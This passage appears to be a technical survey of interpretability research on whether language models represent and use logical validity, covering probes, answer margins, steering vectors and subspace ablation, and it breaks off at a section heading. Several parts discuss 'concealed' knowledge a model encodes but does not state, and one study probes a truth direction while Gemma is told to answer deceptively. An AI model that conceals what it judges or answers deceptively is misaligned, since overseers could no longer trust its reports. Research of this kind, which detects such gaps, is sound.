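One can estimate how much irrelevant differences between items help a probe by trying to predict the labels without the model's activations. On Villuri and colleagues' items, a rule based on how many words the conclusion shares with the premises had an AUC of 0.759. A classifier trained on the output of a general-purpose text encoder, a separate network that turns text into vectors, reached 0.642. Surface wording therefore predicts the labels fairly well, but much less well than the probe does.

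Foils that use the same words as the true conclusion are a more direct check, because counting words can't separate the two. If the true conclusion is that the application builds successfully and the module passes its tests, the foil might be that the module builds successfully and the application passes its tests. The probe still had an AUC of 0.897 on such foils, although there were only 73.

Even a conclusion with the same words can sound odd, however, and a reader might reject it without looking at the premises. Villuri and colleagues therefore trained probes on activations from prompts with the premises removed. Validity can't be determined without the premises, but these probes still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. Replacing the premises with those of another argument gave 0.828. About two thirds of the original probe's advantage over guessing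 (an AUC of 0.5) was therefore available from the conclusion alone.

The problem was worst for the most common foils. When the foil was the negation of the true conclusion, the probe given no premises scored 0.933, presumably because a negated sentence is often less plausible than the original. When the foil swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the same probe scored only 0.592, while the probe given the premises scored 0.915. This difference is the best evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises. But role swaps made up fewer than one in ten of the foils, so this result is much narrower than the headline figure.

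The choice of task also affects what a probe can pick up. Villuri and colleagues first asked models to write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict whether these were correct. On a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the probes did (an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818 under the strictest marking). The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so wrong answers were easy to spot from the text. An experimenter who asks models to write rebuttals and then probes for good ones would face the same problem. A one-word answer leaves much less for the probe to pick up, and when that word is always YES, the probe can't succeed by detecting which answer the model is about to give.

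### Between the activation and the answer

The model answers YES when its answer margin m, the score for YES minus the score for NO, is above zero. For Qwen3-0.6B, all 1,200 margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. But the margins were usually higher for valid arguments than for foils, with an AUC of 0.887. The model's output therefore ranked the arguments fairly well, but zero was the wrong threshold for separating YES from NO.

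If that is the whole problem, changing the threshold should fix it. Villuri and colleagues replaced zero with a value τ, which they fitted on 29 structures and tested on the 30th. With τ at about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting τ to the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the answers should be YES, did equally well. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, accuracy rose to 82%, and the ranking of the arguments changed fairly little.

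The second stage of training can make chatbots agreeable, but it doesn't seem to explain why Qwen3-0.6B answers YES to nearly everything. The version from before that stage did the same, and its margins had an AUC of 0.91. The 4-billion-parameter version was already well calibrated before the second stage.

The margin is m = u·h, where h is the model's final activation and u is the difference between the vectors the model uses to score YES and NO. It therefore acts as a linear probe with weights taken from the model itself. A trained probe can beat it by using better weights or an earlier layer. Comparing the two probes gives three cases for a model whose answers are no better than chance.

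| Case | AUC of the probe | AUC of the margin | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | moving the threshold |
| Concealed | high | about 0.5 | access to the activations |
| Absent | low | low | neither of these |

Qwen3-0.6B shows mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. The probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's, and 95% of the resampled differences were between 0.057 and 0.096. This difference nearly vanishes in larger models of the same family.

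| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO, though its margins were fine. The probe was right on about 52 of the 82 items that the 4B model got wrong. But its overall accuracy was 95.0%, or about 60 errors, so it must also have missed about 30 items that the model got right. The probe's disagreements with the model therefore don't always reveal what the model "really" judged.

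Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence is good for the cases they tested, which were artificial arguments in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero (a Spearman correlation of −0.93). The correct threshold is not fixed for a given model, since a threshold fitted for one phrasing worked less well for others. Where the average margins differed by two standard deviations, accuracy was between 63% and 75%.

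The three cases also leave out reversed rankings. When the researchers told the 4B model to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't, the AUC of its margin was as low as 0.03. An AUC this close to 0 means the model separated the arguments almost perfectly but attached the letters the wrong way round. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change the ranking.

#### The maze control

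Villuri and colleagues also tested the method on a task with no clues in the wording, because a method that finds hidden verdicts everywhere would be useless. An ant moves about a grid by instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to determine whether a given position is the ant's endpoint. Each incorrect position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the stated conclusion alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the conclusion scored exactly 0.500.

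Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both close to chance. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The method therefore gives low scores when a model can't do the task. The difference between probe and margin was also larger on the short paths than on the logic task, which suggests that concealment may be more common when a model can only partly solve the problem.

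A linear probe misses anything stored nonlinearly or at another position, so its failure on long paths doesn't show that the verdict is absent. Jiang and Zhai make this point about Qwen3.5-9B, which answered yes to nearly all their questions about people in a line. On short lines, a probe could predict the right answer with an AUC of 0.92 or more. At one layer, the AUC on reworded questions fell from 0.98 for lines of 16 people to 0.75 for 64 and 0.54 for 256. The model may lose the answer on long lines, or it may still store it in a way the probe can't detect.

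Some other comparisons of what a model encodes with what it answers leave out the answer margin. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sorts wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about cause and effect into four types, based on a probe's readout and the model's answer. In one type, the probe's readout fits the evidence, but the model's answer follows common sense. The content effect could arise in the same way, if a model encoded an argument as valid but answered "invalid" because the conclusion was absurd. But the probe and the answer alone can't show whether the correct verdict had no effect on the output scores, or affected them but left the margin on the wrong side of the threshold.

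### Equally accurate probes can measure different things

A probe that passes all these tests with an AUC of 1 may still measure something besides an argument's validity. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple proof. In the title, "validity" means that a measurement measures what it is supposed to. Let T be 1 for a valid argument and 0 for an invalid one, and let N be 1 if the conclusion is plausible and 0 if it isn't. One probe computes s₁ = T and another computes s₂ = T + 0.6N. Both have an AUC of 1, since s₂ is at least 1 for valid arguments and at most 0.6 for invalid ones, but s₂ also depends on plausibility.

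| Argument | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 1 | 1.6 |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 1 | 1 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 0 | 0.6 |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 0 | 0 |

Both probes rank every valid argument above every invalid one, so both have an AUC of 1. The same is true for any weight on N between 0 and 1. But s₂ rises when the conclusion is made more plausible and the logic stays the same. A researcher who used s₂ to test the model for a content effect would find one, even if it came entirely from the probe.

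Klein calls an attribute like N a nuisance, and measured how much real probes depend on one, using reviews and biographies rather than arguments. In one experiment, probes were trained to predict from a model's activations whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service, and the nuisance was whether the reviewer liked the food. The two opinions agreed in 90% of the training data. Several probes for Qwen2.5-7B had AUCs that were statistically equivalent to the best one. When people rewrote only what the review said about the food, these probes' service scores moved by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. In another experiment, probes were trained to distinguish surgeons from nurses. Changing only the person's gender moved the scores of 65 equivalent probes by 9% to 42% of the distance between the two jobs.

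The main cause was the correlation in the training data. Klein also trained probes to recognise negative product reviews, with first-person wording ("I", "my") as the nuisance feature. In ordinary reviews, first-person wording is unrelated to how positive a review is, but probes trained on a set where the two were correlated relied on it. When the two were uncorrelated in the training data, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, although some of it remained for the restaurant reviews.

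The probe's training set should contain as many valid arguments with implausible conclusions as with plausible ones, and likewise for invalid arguments. Villuri and colleagues' main test lacks this balance, which is why a probe could do so well without the premises. Negation should be balanced too, and *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) does this with 2,680 items for each combination of validity and positive or negative wording.

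If balanced data aren't available, Klein's results suggest choosing the probe by its AUC on items where target and nuisance conflict, such as valid arguments with absurd conclusions and invalid ones with sensible conclusions. For a probe that separates surgeons from nurses, this reduced the effect of gender on the score from 22% to 13% of the difference between the two jobs. The effect fell to 3% when the candidates included probes with the gender direction removed. AUC fell by at most 0.002. The method works only for nuisances the researcher has thought of, so a probe that ignores plausibility could still depend on sentence length.

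### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Even a probe that measured only validity would not show whether the model uses that information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this question in tiny two-layer models trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. It might keep count of how many are open, as someone following a debate might count unanswered objections. Probes could read that count, known as depth, from the activations, with a correlation of 0.67 between the predicted and true values on the harder versions of the task.

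But removing the directions that the probe used for depth didn't lower the models' accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random bracket lowered it by about 1. The models solved the task by attending to the matching bracket. Depth may still play a role, since Sharma and colleagues found signs that it helps direct this attention, but the models didn't need the directions that the probe had found.

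In a large model, the layer where a probe works best may be the wrong place to look for an effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, but never stated it. The researchers then probed the model for the other speaker's level. Accuracy was highest at layer 8 of 80, where it reached 79% (chance is 25%), and fell to near chance by layer 40.

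To find out where the information had an effect, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise, added the difference between their activations at a given layer, and measured the result with a probe at the last layer. The size of the effect at layer L is

E(L) = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target),

where each p is the last-layer probe's confidence in the level from the conversation that supplied the difference. The target is the conversation that received it. E(L) is 1 if the change carries through completely and 0 if it disappears on the way. At layer 8, where the probe had worked best, E was 0.01. It was 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40 onwards, where the probe was barely better than guessing.

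The low figure at layer 8 is more informative than the high ones. The change is the entire difference between two activations, so adding it just before the last layer almost turns one into the other, and E has to approach 1 there whatever the attribute. Measuring the effect with a probe is also awkward at a layer where probes do poorly. But the near-zero effect at layer 8 shows that later layers didn't depend on the information there, presumably because they could get it again from the earlier text.

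A single probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model judged factual statements as true or false after an instruction to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, drawn from a set of thousands. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe, and separately by their effect on the answer margin. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

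Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the contrast was weaker, at 12% against 8.5%. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and the model didn't become more accurate. Given Villuri and colleagues' results, this pattern is a reason for caution, because removing features could have lowered every margin a little without changing the model's judgment of any particular statement.

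In some cases, the probe's direction has no measurable effect. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe on Minerva-7B that told true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed only three of the model's outputs, and removing the direction for an unrelated word had as large an effect.

These results limit what a probe's success alone can show. Villuri and colleagues' probe uses a weighted sum of the activations at layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B to separate valid conclusions from foils. It works on proofs with structures absent from its training data, and more accurately than the wording alone allows. This counts against the model having memorised each proof, but a collection of loosely related heuristics could produce the same result. The result also doesn't show that the model uses the information at layer 18 to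 decide its answer.

The answer margin is stronger evidence than the probe in one respect, because it determines the answer. Any information about validity in the margin can therefore affect the verdict, as moving the threshold showed. However, like the probe, the margin may reflect the plausibility of the conclusion as well as the validity of the argument. To separate the two, and to find out which earlier activations the margin depends on, we have to change the activations and see which verdicts change. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) did this with directions that alter a model's validity judgments.

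## Steering validity and plausibility judgments

Steering a model means adding a vector to its activations and checking whether its answers change as predicted. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi used this method to investigate where the content effect comes from. They studied ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

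The models judged 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises in classical syllogistic logic, filled in with ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half the conclusions are true and half are false, and about 42% of the arguments are valid. For example, "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist, but its conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises.

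### Computing a content effect

The table shows how Qwen2.5-32B did on the test items when it had to answer "valid" or "invalid" directly.

| Argument | Conclusion | Accuracy | Share called valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | plausible | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Valid | implausible | 60.92% | 60.92% |
| Invalid | plausible | 67.50% | 32.50% |
| Invalid | implausible | 98.04% | 1.96% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect (CE) as

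CE = ½ × {[A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)] + [A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible)]},

where A is the accuracy on each group. Here CE = ½ × [(1.0000 − 0.6092) + (0.9804 − 0.6750)] = 0.348.

The last column shows that a plausible conclusion raised the share of "valid" verdicts by 39 percentage points among the valid arguments and by 31 points among the invalid ones. The content effect is the average of these two increases. A model that called every argument valid would have a content effect of 0 and an accuracy of 50%, so a low content effect is a good result only if accuracy is high.

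When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell to 0.096 and its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 94.6%. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 for step-by-step answers. Only Qwen3-32B didn't improve, and it had almost no content effect to begin with.

### One vector, two verdicts

The researchers took the activations at the last token before the verdict and built a difference-in-means vector at each layer:

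v_validity = μ_valid − μ_invalid.

Here μ_valid is the average activation over the arguments that the model called valid, and μ_invalid is the average over those it called invalid. For the plausibility vector, the model judged 1,056 of the conclusions on their own, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for those it called true and those it called false. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the items by the model's answers instead of the correct ones because they wanted to capture how the model itself judged each item.

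If activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before "valid" and (1, 2) before "invalid", the vector would be (2, −1). Adding it to (1.2, 1.9), the activation for an argument the model is about to call invalid, gives (3.2, 0.9), which is close to the average for "valid".

Steering power (SP) is the share of verdicts that change when the experimenter adds the vector to items that the model answered negatively and subtracts it from those it answered positively:

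SP = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ′ᵢ ≠ ŷᵢ],

where ŷᵢ is the model's original answer to item i, ŷ′ᵢ is its answer after steering, and the bracket counts 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Both vectors had a steering power close to 1 in the late layers and close to 0 in the early ones.

Steering a task with its own vector provides weak evidence, because adding the vector just before the output should change the answer almost automatically, as in the last layers of Okamoto and Sarti's experiment. Steering one task with the other task's vector is more informative, and this also worked. In nine of the ten models, the plausibility vector flipped more than 75% of validity verdicts at one or more layers, and the validity vector flipped plausibility judgments similarly. In the exception, Qwen3-4B, steering power across tasks reached about 0.5.

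The two vectors also point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(u, w) = u·w / (|u| |w|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors with opposite directions. The average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors was between 0.53 and 0.64 for Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B.

As controls, the researchers built one vector for whether a term is broader or narrower than another (hypernymy) and one for whether a request is harmful or harmless. The validity vector had a similarity of 0.10 to 0.13 with one of these vectors and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other.

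To test whether similarity goes with bias, they collected 57 data points from the ten models, using up to three wordings of the prompt with and without step-by-step reasoning. The fitted relation was

CE = −0.260 + 0.557 × similarity + 0.188 × (1 if the model answers directly, otherwise 0).

At a similarity of 0.6, the regression predicts a content effect of 0.26 for direct answers and 0.07 for step-by-step ones. The coefficient on similarity is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 1.01, so the strength of the relation is very uncertain. Similarity was about the same with and without step-by-step reasoning, so it can't explain why that reasoning reduces the content effect.

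#### Reducing the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate the two concepts. They subtracted the average activation on all plausibility questions from the average on all validity questions, multiplied the result by 1.5, and added it to the model's activations while it judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.072 when applied at layer 43 of 64.

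Accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%, which suggests that the intervention caused new errors. The published accuracy and content effect determine the error rates, because accuracy is the plain average over the four groups, and the content effect is the error rate on arguments where plausibility points to the wrong verdict minus the error rate on arguments where it points to the right one. Steering lowered the error rate on the first kind of argument from about 36% to 21%, but raised it on the second kind from about 1% to 14%. Nearly half of the reduction in the content effect therefore came from new errors on the second kind.

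The result for Qwen3-14B looks much better, with the content effect falling from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70%. But the paper's first table gives the same accuracy, 96.70%, for this model with step-by-step reasoning and no steering. The latest version of the paper still has 96.70% in both places, although its appendix gives the step-by-step accuracy as 98.47%. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the gain in accuracy needs confirmation.

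### Steering towards correct answers

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built their vector from the difference between right and wrong answers. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms from 24 schemes and ran each model on 2,400 of them. They then subtracted the average activation for the arguments it misjudged from the average for those it judged correctly. Calling this difference Δφ, they replaced the activation φ(x) for a new argument x with

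φ(x) + α × Δφ,

where α sets the strength of the steering. They did this in the third quarter of the layers, where probes read validity best, and tried values of α from −3 to 3.

For two models, no fixed value of α improved the ratio of accuracy to content effect compared with no steering. K-CAST, a method developed for these models, chooses the sign of α separately for each argument. It stores the activations of the training arguments, along with whether each argument is valid, and finds the stored activations most similar to those of the new argument. If most of these come from valid arguments, it subtracts the vector, and otherwise it adds it. The table gives some results for models that answered without worked examples, with content effects in percentage points.

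| Model | Steering | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | α = −0.9 | 58.17% | 73.56% | 44.04 | 6.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | α = 0.9 | 78.27% | 85.10% | 30.77 | 14.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | α = 0.6 | 85.00% | 83.27% | 8.46 | 1.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | α = −1.5 | 88.85% | 89.90% | 5.39 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 77.79% | 92.60% | 17.50 | 4.04 |

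These content effects aren't comparable with the ones above because Valentino and colleagues average two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. For Qwen2.5-32B's figures in the first table, this measure gives about 20 points instead of 35. More importantly, it counts a preference for one answer, regardless of content, as a content effect. A model that always answered "valid" would have an accuracy of 50% and a content effect of 50 points. Llama 3.2 1B started at 58% and 44 points, so much of its improvement may come from losing such a preference.

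The signs in the table also suggest that the vector doesn't represent correct reasoning. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B did best when the researchers subtracted the vector, which steers them away from the activations that went with correct answers. Valentino and colleagues found that adding the vector generally raised accuracy on invalid arguments and subtracting it raised accuracy on valid ones. The vector apparently moves the model's answers between "valid" and "invalid".

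This changes how to interpret K-CAST's 15-point gain. If the vector can push the answer either way, and the stored neighbours determine which way, then the 92.60% accuracy mostly measures how well the neighbours' labels predict whether the new argument is valid. Like a probe's success, this is evidence that the activations contain information about validity, but it doesn't show that steering made the model reason better. The neighbours may also share the new argument's form, since all the arguments come from the same 24 schemes.

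The effects on other reasoning tasks were mixed. With the vectors from syllogisms, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B improved by 3 to 4 points on ProntoQA, a test of deduction over several premises, but Gemma 2 9B dropped from 62.2% to 52.2%.

### Two confused concepts or one signal for "yes"

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the models conflate validity with plausibility. They suggest that the training data cause this, because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so training does little to teach a model the difference. On this reading, steering towards "plausible" also shifts the model's representation of an argument towards "valid".

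There is another reading. "Valid" and "true" are both ways of saying "yes, that's right", so both vectors may contain a general signal for a positive answer. Suppose that the validity vector is c + s and the plausibility vector is d + s, where c and d are specific to each concept, s is the shared answer signal, and all three are at right angles to one another. Then

cos = |s|² / √[(|c|² + |s|²)(|d|² + |s|²)].

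If c, d and s have the same length, the cosine is 0.5. If s is a third longer than the other two, it is 0.64. Two entirely separate concepts plus an answer signal of moderate size would therefore produce the similarities the researchers found.

The hypernymy control uses the same terms as the syllogisms, so it rules out shared vocabulary as the explanation. Both controls show that not every two-way choice produces similar vectors. But neither "hypernym or hyponym" nor "harmful or harmless" has an answer that means yes, so the controls don't test for a shared signal of agreement.

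*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) found a neuron that raises the scores of "true" and "yes" together while lowering the score of "false". In *From Directions to Cones* (2025), steering models along a truth direction worked about equally well whether the allowed answers were "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false". When the models could answer freely, they occasionally replied "Sí" or "Nein", so the effect wasn't tied to particular English words.

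#### Judgment and expression

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read a model's judgments from its final layer just before it answered, including whether one statement follows from another. When they negated that question, so that "yes" meant the statement did not follow, the probe's AUC fell to 0.504, which is no better than guessing. A probe that tracked only the logical relation would have been unaffected, so this one was also reading how the model was about to express its judgment.

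Jang and colleagues separated the two by comparing activations for the same input under different instructions. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically about eight. If the columns of E are these directions and w is the probe's weights, the corrected probe is

(I − EEᵀ)w,

which is w with its components along those directions taken out. Under the negated question, its AUC was 0.827. The model's judgment was therefore still there, alongside a separate signal for the form of the answer.

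When the task was to judge whether an answer was correct, the original probe did equally well halfway through the layers under the normal question, the negated question, and an instruction to say "no" for correct (AUCs of 0.78 to 0.79). Nine tenths of the way through, the AUCs were 0.81, 0.63 and 0.65, respectively. The validity and plausibility vectors are effective in the late layers, where the form of the answer has begun to interfere with the probe.

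#### Late steering as a label switch

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a case in which steering only changed the label. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it, and it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. Yuan and Vlachos built a vector from the difference between the model's successes and failures and added it at layer 13 of 16. With steering, the model correctly answered every problem of the kinds it had failed.

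They then used the same vector on 500 problems of a kind the model normally got right 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the model now called 298 true inferences contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the score of the label "contradiction" gave the same accuracies as the vector. Steering only at the final label fixed all the errors, whereas steering only during the written reasoning that came before it fixed none.

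The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. According to its text, no strength restores one kind of problem without damaging the other, but one of its tables reports perfect accuracy at several lower strengths. The test is still good, and the problem it exposes also applies to Bertolazzi and colleagues' vectors. Llama's successes and failures differed in the label it gave, and so do Bertolazzi and colleagues' groups, because they sorted items by the model's answers. They also steered at the last token before the verdict, so steering after step-by-step reasoning could overturn a conclusion that the model had just argued for.

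Steering often works only in layers near the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found some concepts in a model's activations at many layers, but steering with them worked only in late layers, where the vector lined up with the words of the answer. An experimenter can check for this alignment by computing which words a vector makes more likely. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) did this for vectors that make a model backtrack in its reasoning. Boosts to particular words explained the effects of vectors from later layers, but not those of a vector from layer 10, which was also better at producing backtracking. Bertolazzi and colleagues don't report this check for the validity vector.

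The regression is the best evidence that the models confuse the concepts. If the similarity came only from a shared "yes" signal, one wouldn't expect models with more similar vectors to have larger content effects. But the "yes" signal might itself link plausibility to validity. A true conclusion could partly activate this signal while the model judges the argument, which would push the verdict towards "valid". The push would matter most when the verdict was close. This could explain why step-by-step reasoning reduces the content effect, because Bertolazzi and colleagues found that many direct verdicts lay near the boundary between "valid" and "invalid", while verdicts after step-by-step reasoning lay well away from it.

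### Vectors that work without finding the concept

Suppose that an experimenter ruled out the answer signal. Successful steering would still not prove that the vector stands for validity.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026) tested the common inference that a model represents a concept if steering toward it works. If a steering vector encodes a concept, breaking it down with a sparse autoencoder should turn up the features for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B, the right features were among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, not significantly better than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts. The vectors may still be meaningful, since the autoencoder's features may describe the concepts poorly. But the results show that a vector's effect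 on behaviour and its relation to known features need to be tested separately.

Successful steering with a vector doesn't show that its direction is the model's own representation, because many vectors can have nearly the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, added components at right angles to steering vectors and found that the altered vectors worked nearly as well.

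A vector may also depend on the question format. Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied vectors that cause a model to perform a task learned from examples in the prompt. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles, although both causally affected the model's performance. Similarly, a validity vector from prompts that ask for "valid" or "invalid" might point in a very different direction from one from prompts that ask the model to choose the conclusion that follows.

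If steering with a validity vector also changes plausibility judgments, or the reverse, this is only limited evidence that the model confuses the two, because steering often has side effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that steering a single feature often affects many concepts, even when the features for those concepts are separate. Cosine similarity between vectors doesn't show that they affect behaviour. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B had similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, but steering with them did not change the model's behaviour.

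Steering with a difference in means doesn't always work. Walsh and Barkett (*Representation Without Control*, 2026) built such a vector for whether a gain or loss was still on paper or already settled, a distinction that affects how people gamble. The vector separated the two kinds of prompt in Gemma 3 4B, including prompts written by a different author. But adding it at layer 18 barely changed the model's bets, and the median change was zero at every strength they tried.

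### Telling the two readings apart

Negating the questions would help distinguish whether the model confuses validity with plausibility or whether the vectors for the two merely share a "yes" component. The experimenter builds one plausibility vector from the question "Is this statement true?" and another from "Is this statement false?", with both pointing towards the statements the model believes. For the second question, that means pointing from "yes" answers towards "no" answers. The experimenter then adds each vector while the model judges arguments, using both a normal and a negated question. The table shows which way each vector should move the verdict.

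| Question behind the vector | Question about the argument | If the model confuses the concepts | If the vector carries "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this statement true? | Is this argument valid? | towards valid | towards valid |
| Is this statement false? | Is this argument valid? | towards valid | towards invalid |
| Is this statement true? | Is this argument invalid? | towards valid | towards invalid |
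| Is this statement false? | Is this argument invalid? | towards valid | towards valid |

Bertolazzi and colleagues ran only the first of these combinations, for which both readings predict the same result. A vector that encoded both would have strong effects in the first and last rows and weak or reversed effects in the middle. Changing the answer words to A and B would not be enough, because Jang and colleagues' probe transferred almost perfectly to letters and failed only when the instructions changed what a positive answer meant.

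Their steering results show why both parts matter. Adding their probe's direction at an intermediate layer moved the model towards judging an answer correct in all three answer formats. The answer margin rose by 2.39 per unit when the model answered yes or no, by 1.30 when A meant correct, and by 0.46 when B did. The direction therefore carried something about the judgment in every format, but the size of its effect depended heavily on the format. They leave steering the judgment and its expression separately to future work.

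The experimenter should also add the hypernymy and harmlessness vectors while the model judges validity. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the directions of these vectors with that of the validity vector, but they report steering across tasks only for validity and plausibility. If the harmlessness vector also flipped most validity verdicts, the plausibility vector's success would be weak evidence of a specific link between plausibility and validity. Other useful comparisons would be raising the score of the word "valid" directly and adding a random vector of the same length.

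Steering at middle layers would be more informative than steering at late ones, because the form of the answer interferes less there. But a failure at those layers would be hard to interpret, because the model might not use the vector's direction to judge validity, or later layers might recompute the verdict from the text, as they seem to have done with the speaker's expertise in Okamoto and Sarti's experiment. Removing a direction at every layer, instead of adding it at one, would make the second explanation less likely.

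## Removing or keeping only the activations that carry logical inference

Steering shows that adding a vector changes a model's answers, but the model may not rely on that vector without steering. Researchers test for reliance by deleting part of the activations, which is called ablation. If the model can then no longer tell valid arguments from invalid ones, the deleted part was necessary. The opposite experiment keeps only that part of the activations. If the model can still tell valid and invalid arguments apart, that part was sufficient.

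The experimenter also has to test the model on unrelated tasks. Deleting everything the model has computed about the word "if" would impair its judgment of conditional arguments, but also its understanding of contracts and recipes.

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Hope Kean and Enric Boix-Adserà ran both experiments on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Kean and others had earlier found a network in the human brain that specialises in formal reasoning and is separate from the language network. Kean and Boix-Adserà wanted to know whether language models have something similar.

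### The minimal viable subspace

A subspace consists of all the vectors one can make by combining a few chosen directions, and its rank is the number of directions needed. Let the columns of U be such directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The two interventions are

keep: h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

delete: h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ),

where h is the activation and μ is the average activation over neutral text. UUᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Suppose that activations had only three numbers, with μ = (1, 1, 1) and h = (3, 2, 5), and that the subspace was the first number. Keeping it would give (3, 1, 1), and deleting it would give (1, 2, 5). Kean and Boix-Adserà change the activations of every token at one layer and let the later layers run normally.

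They chose U by training it for the keep intervention. The training minimises the KL divergence

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

where p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives to token t as its answer, and q(t) is the probability after the intervention. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Correct answers play no part in the training, so the subspace has to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

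Kean and Boix-Adserà repeated this at 15 layers of each model and for several ranks to find the smallest rank that preserved accuracy. They call the result a minimal viable subspace, though its rank is only an upper bound on the true minimum because training can miss a smaller solution. In Qwen3-8B, training got stuck at layers 6 to 14 with a divergence near ln 2 (0.69), the value when a confident answer becomes a 50/50 guess. From layer 6 onwards, a single number in the activation accounted for 99.98% of the variance. Forcing the subspace to include that number and one other cut the divergence at layer 6 from about 0.67 to 0.0034. Without this fix, it would have seemed that no small subspace was sufficient there.

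### Four forms of conditional argument

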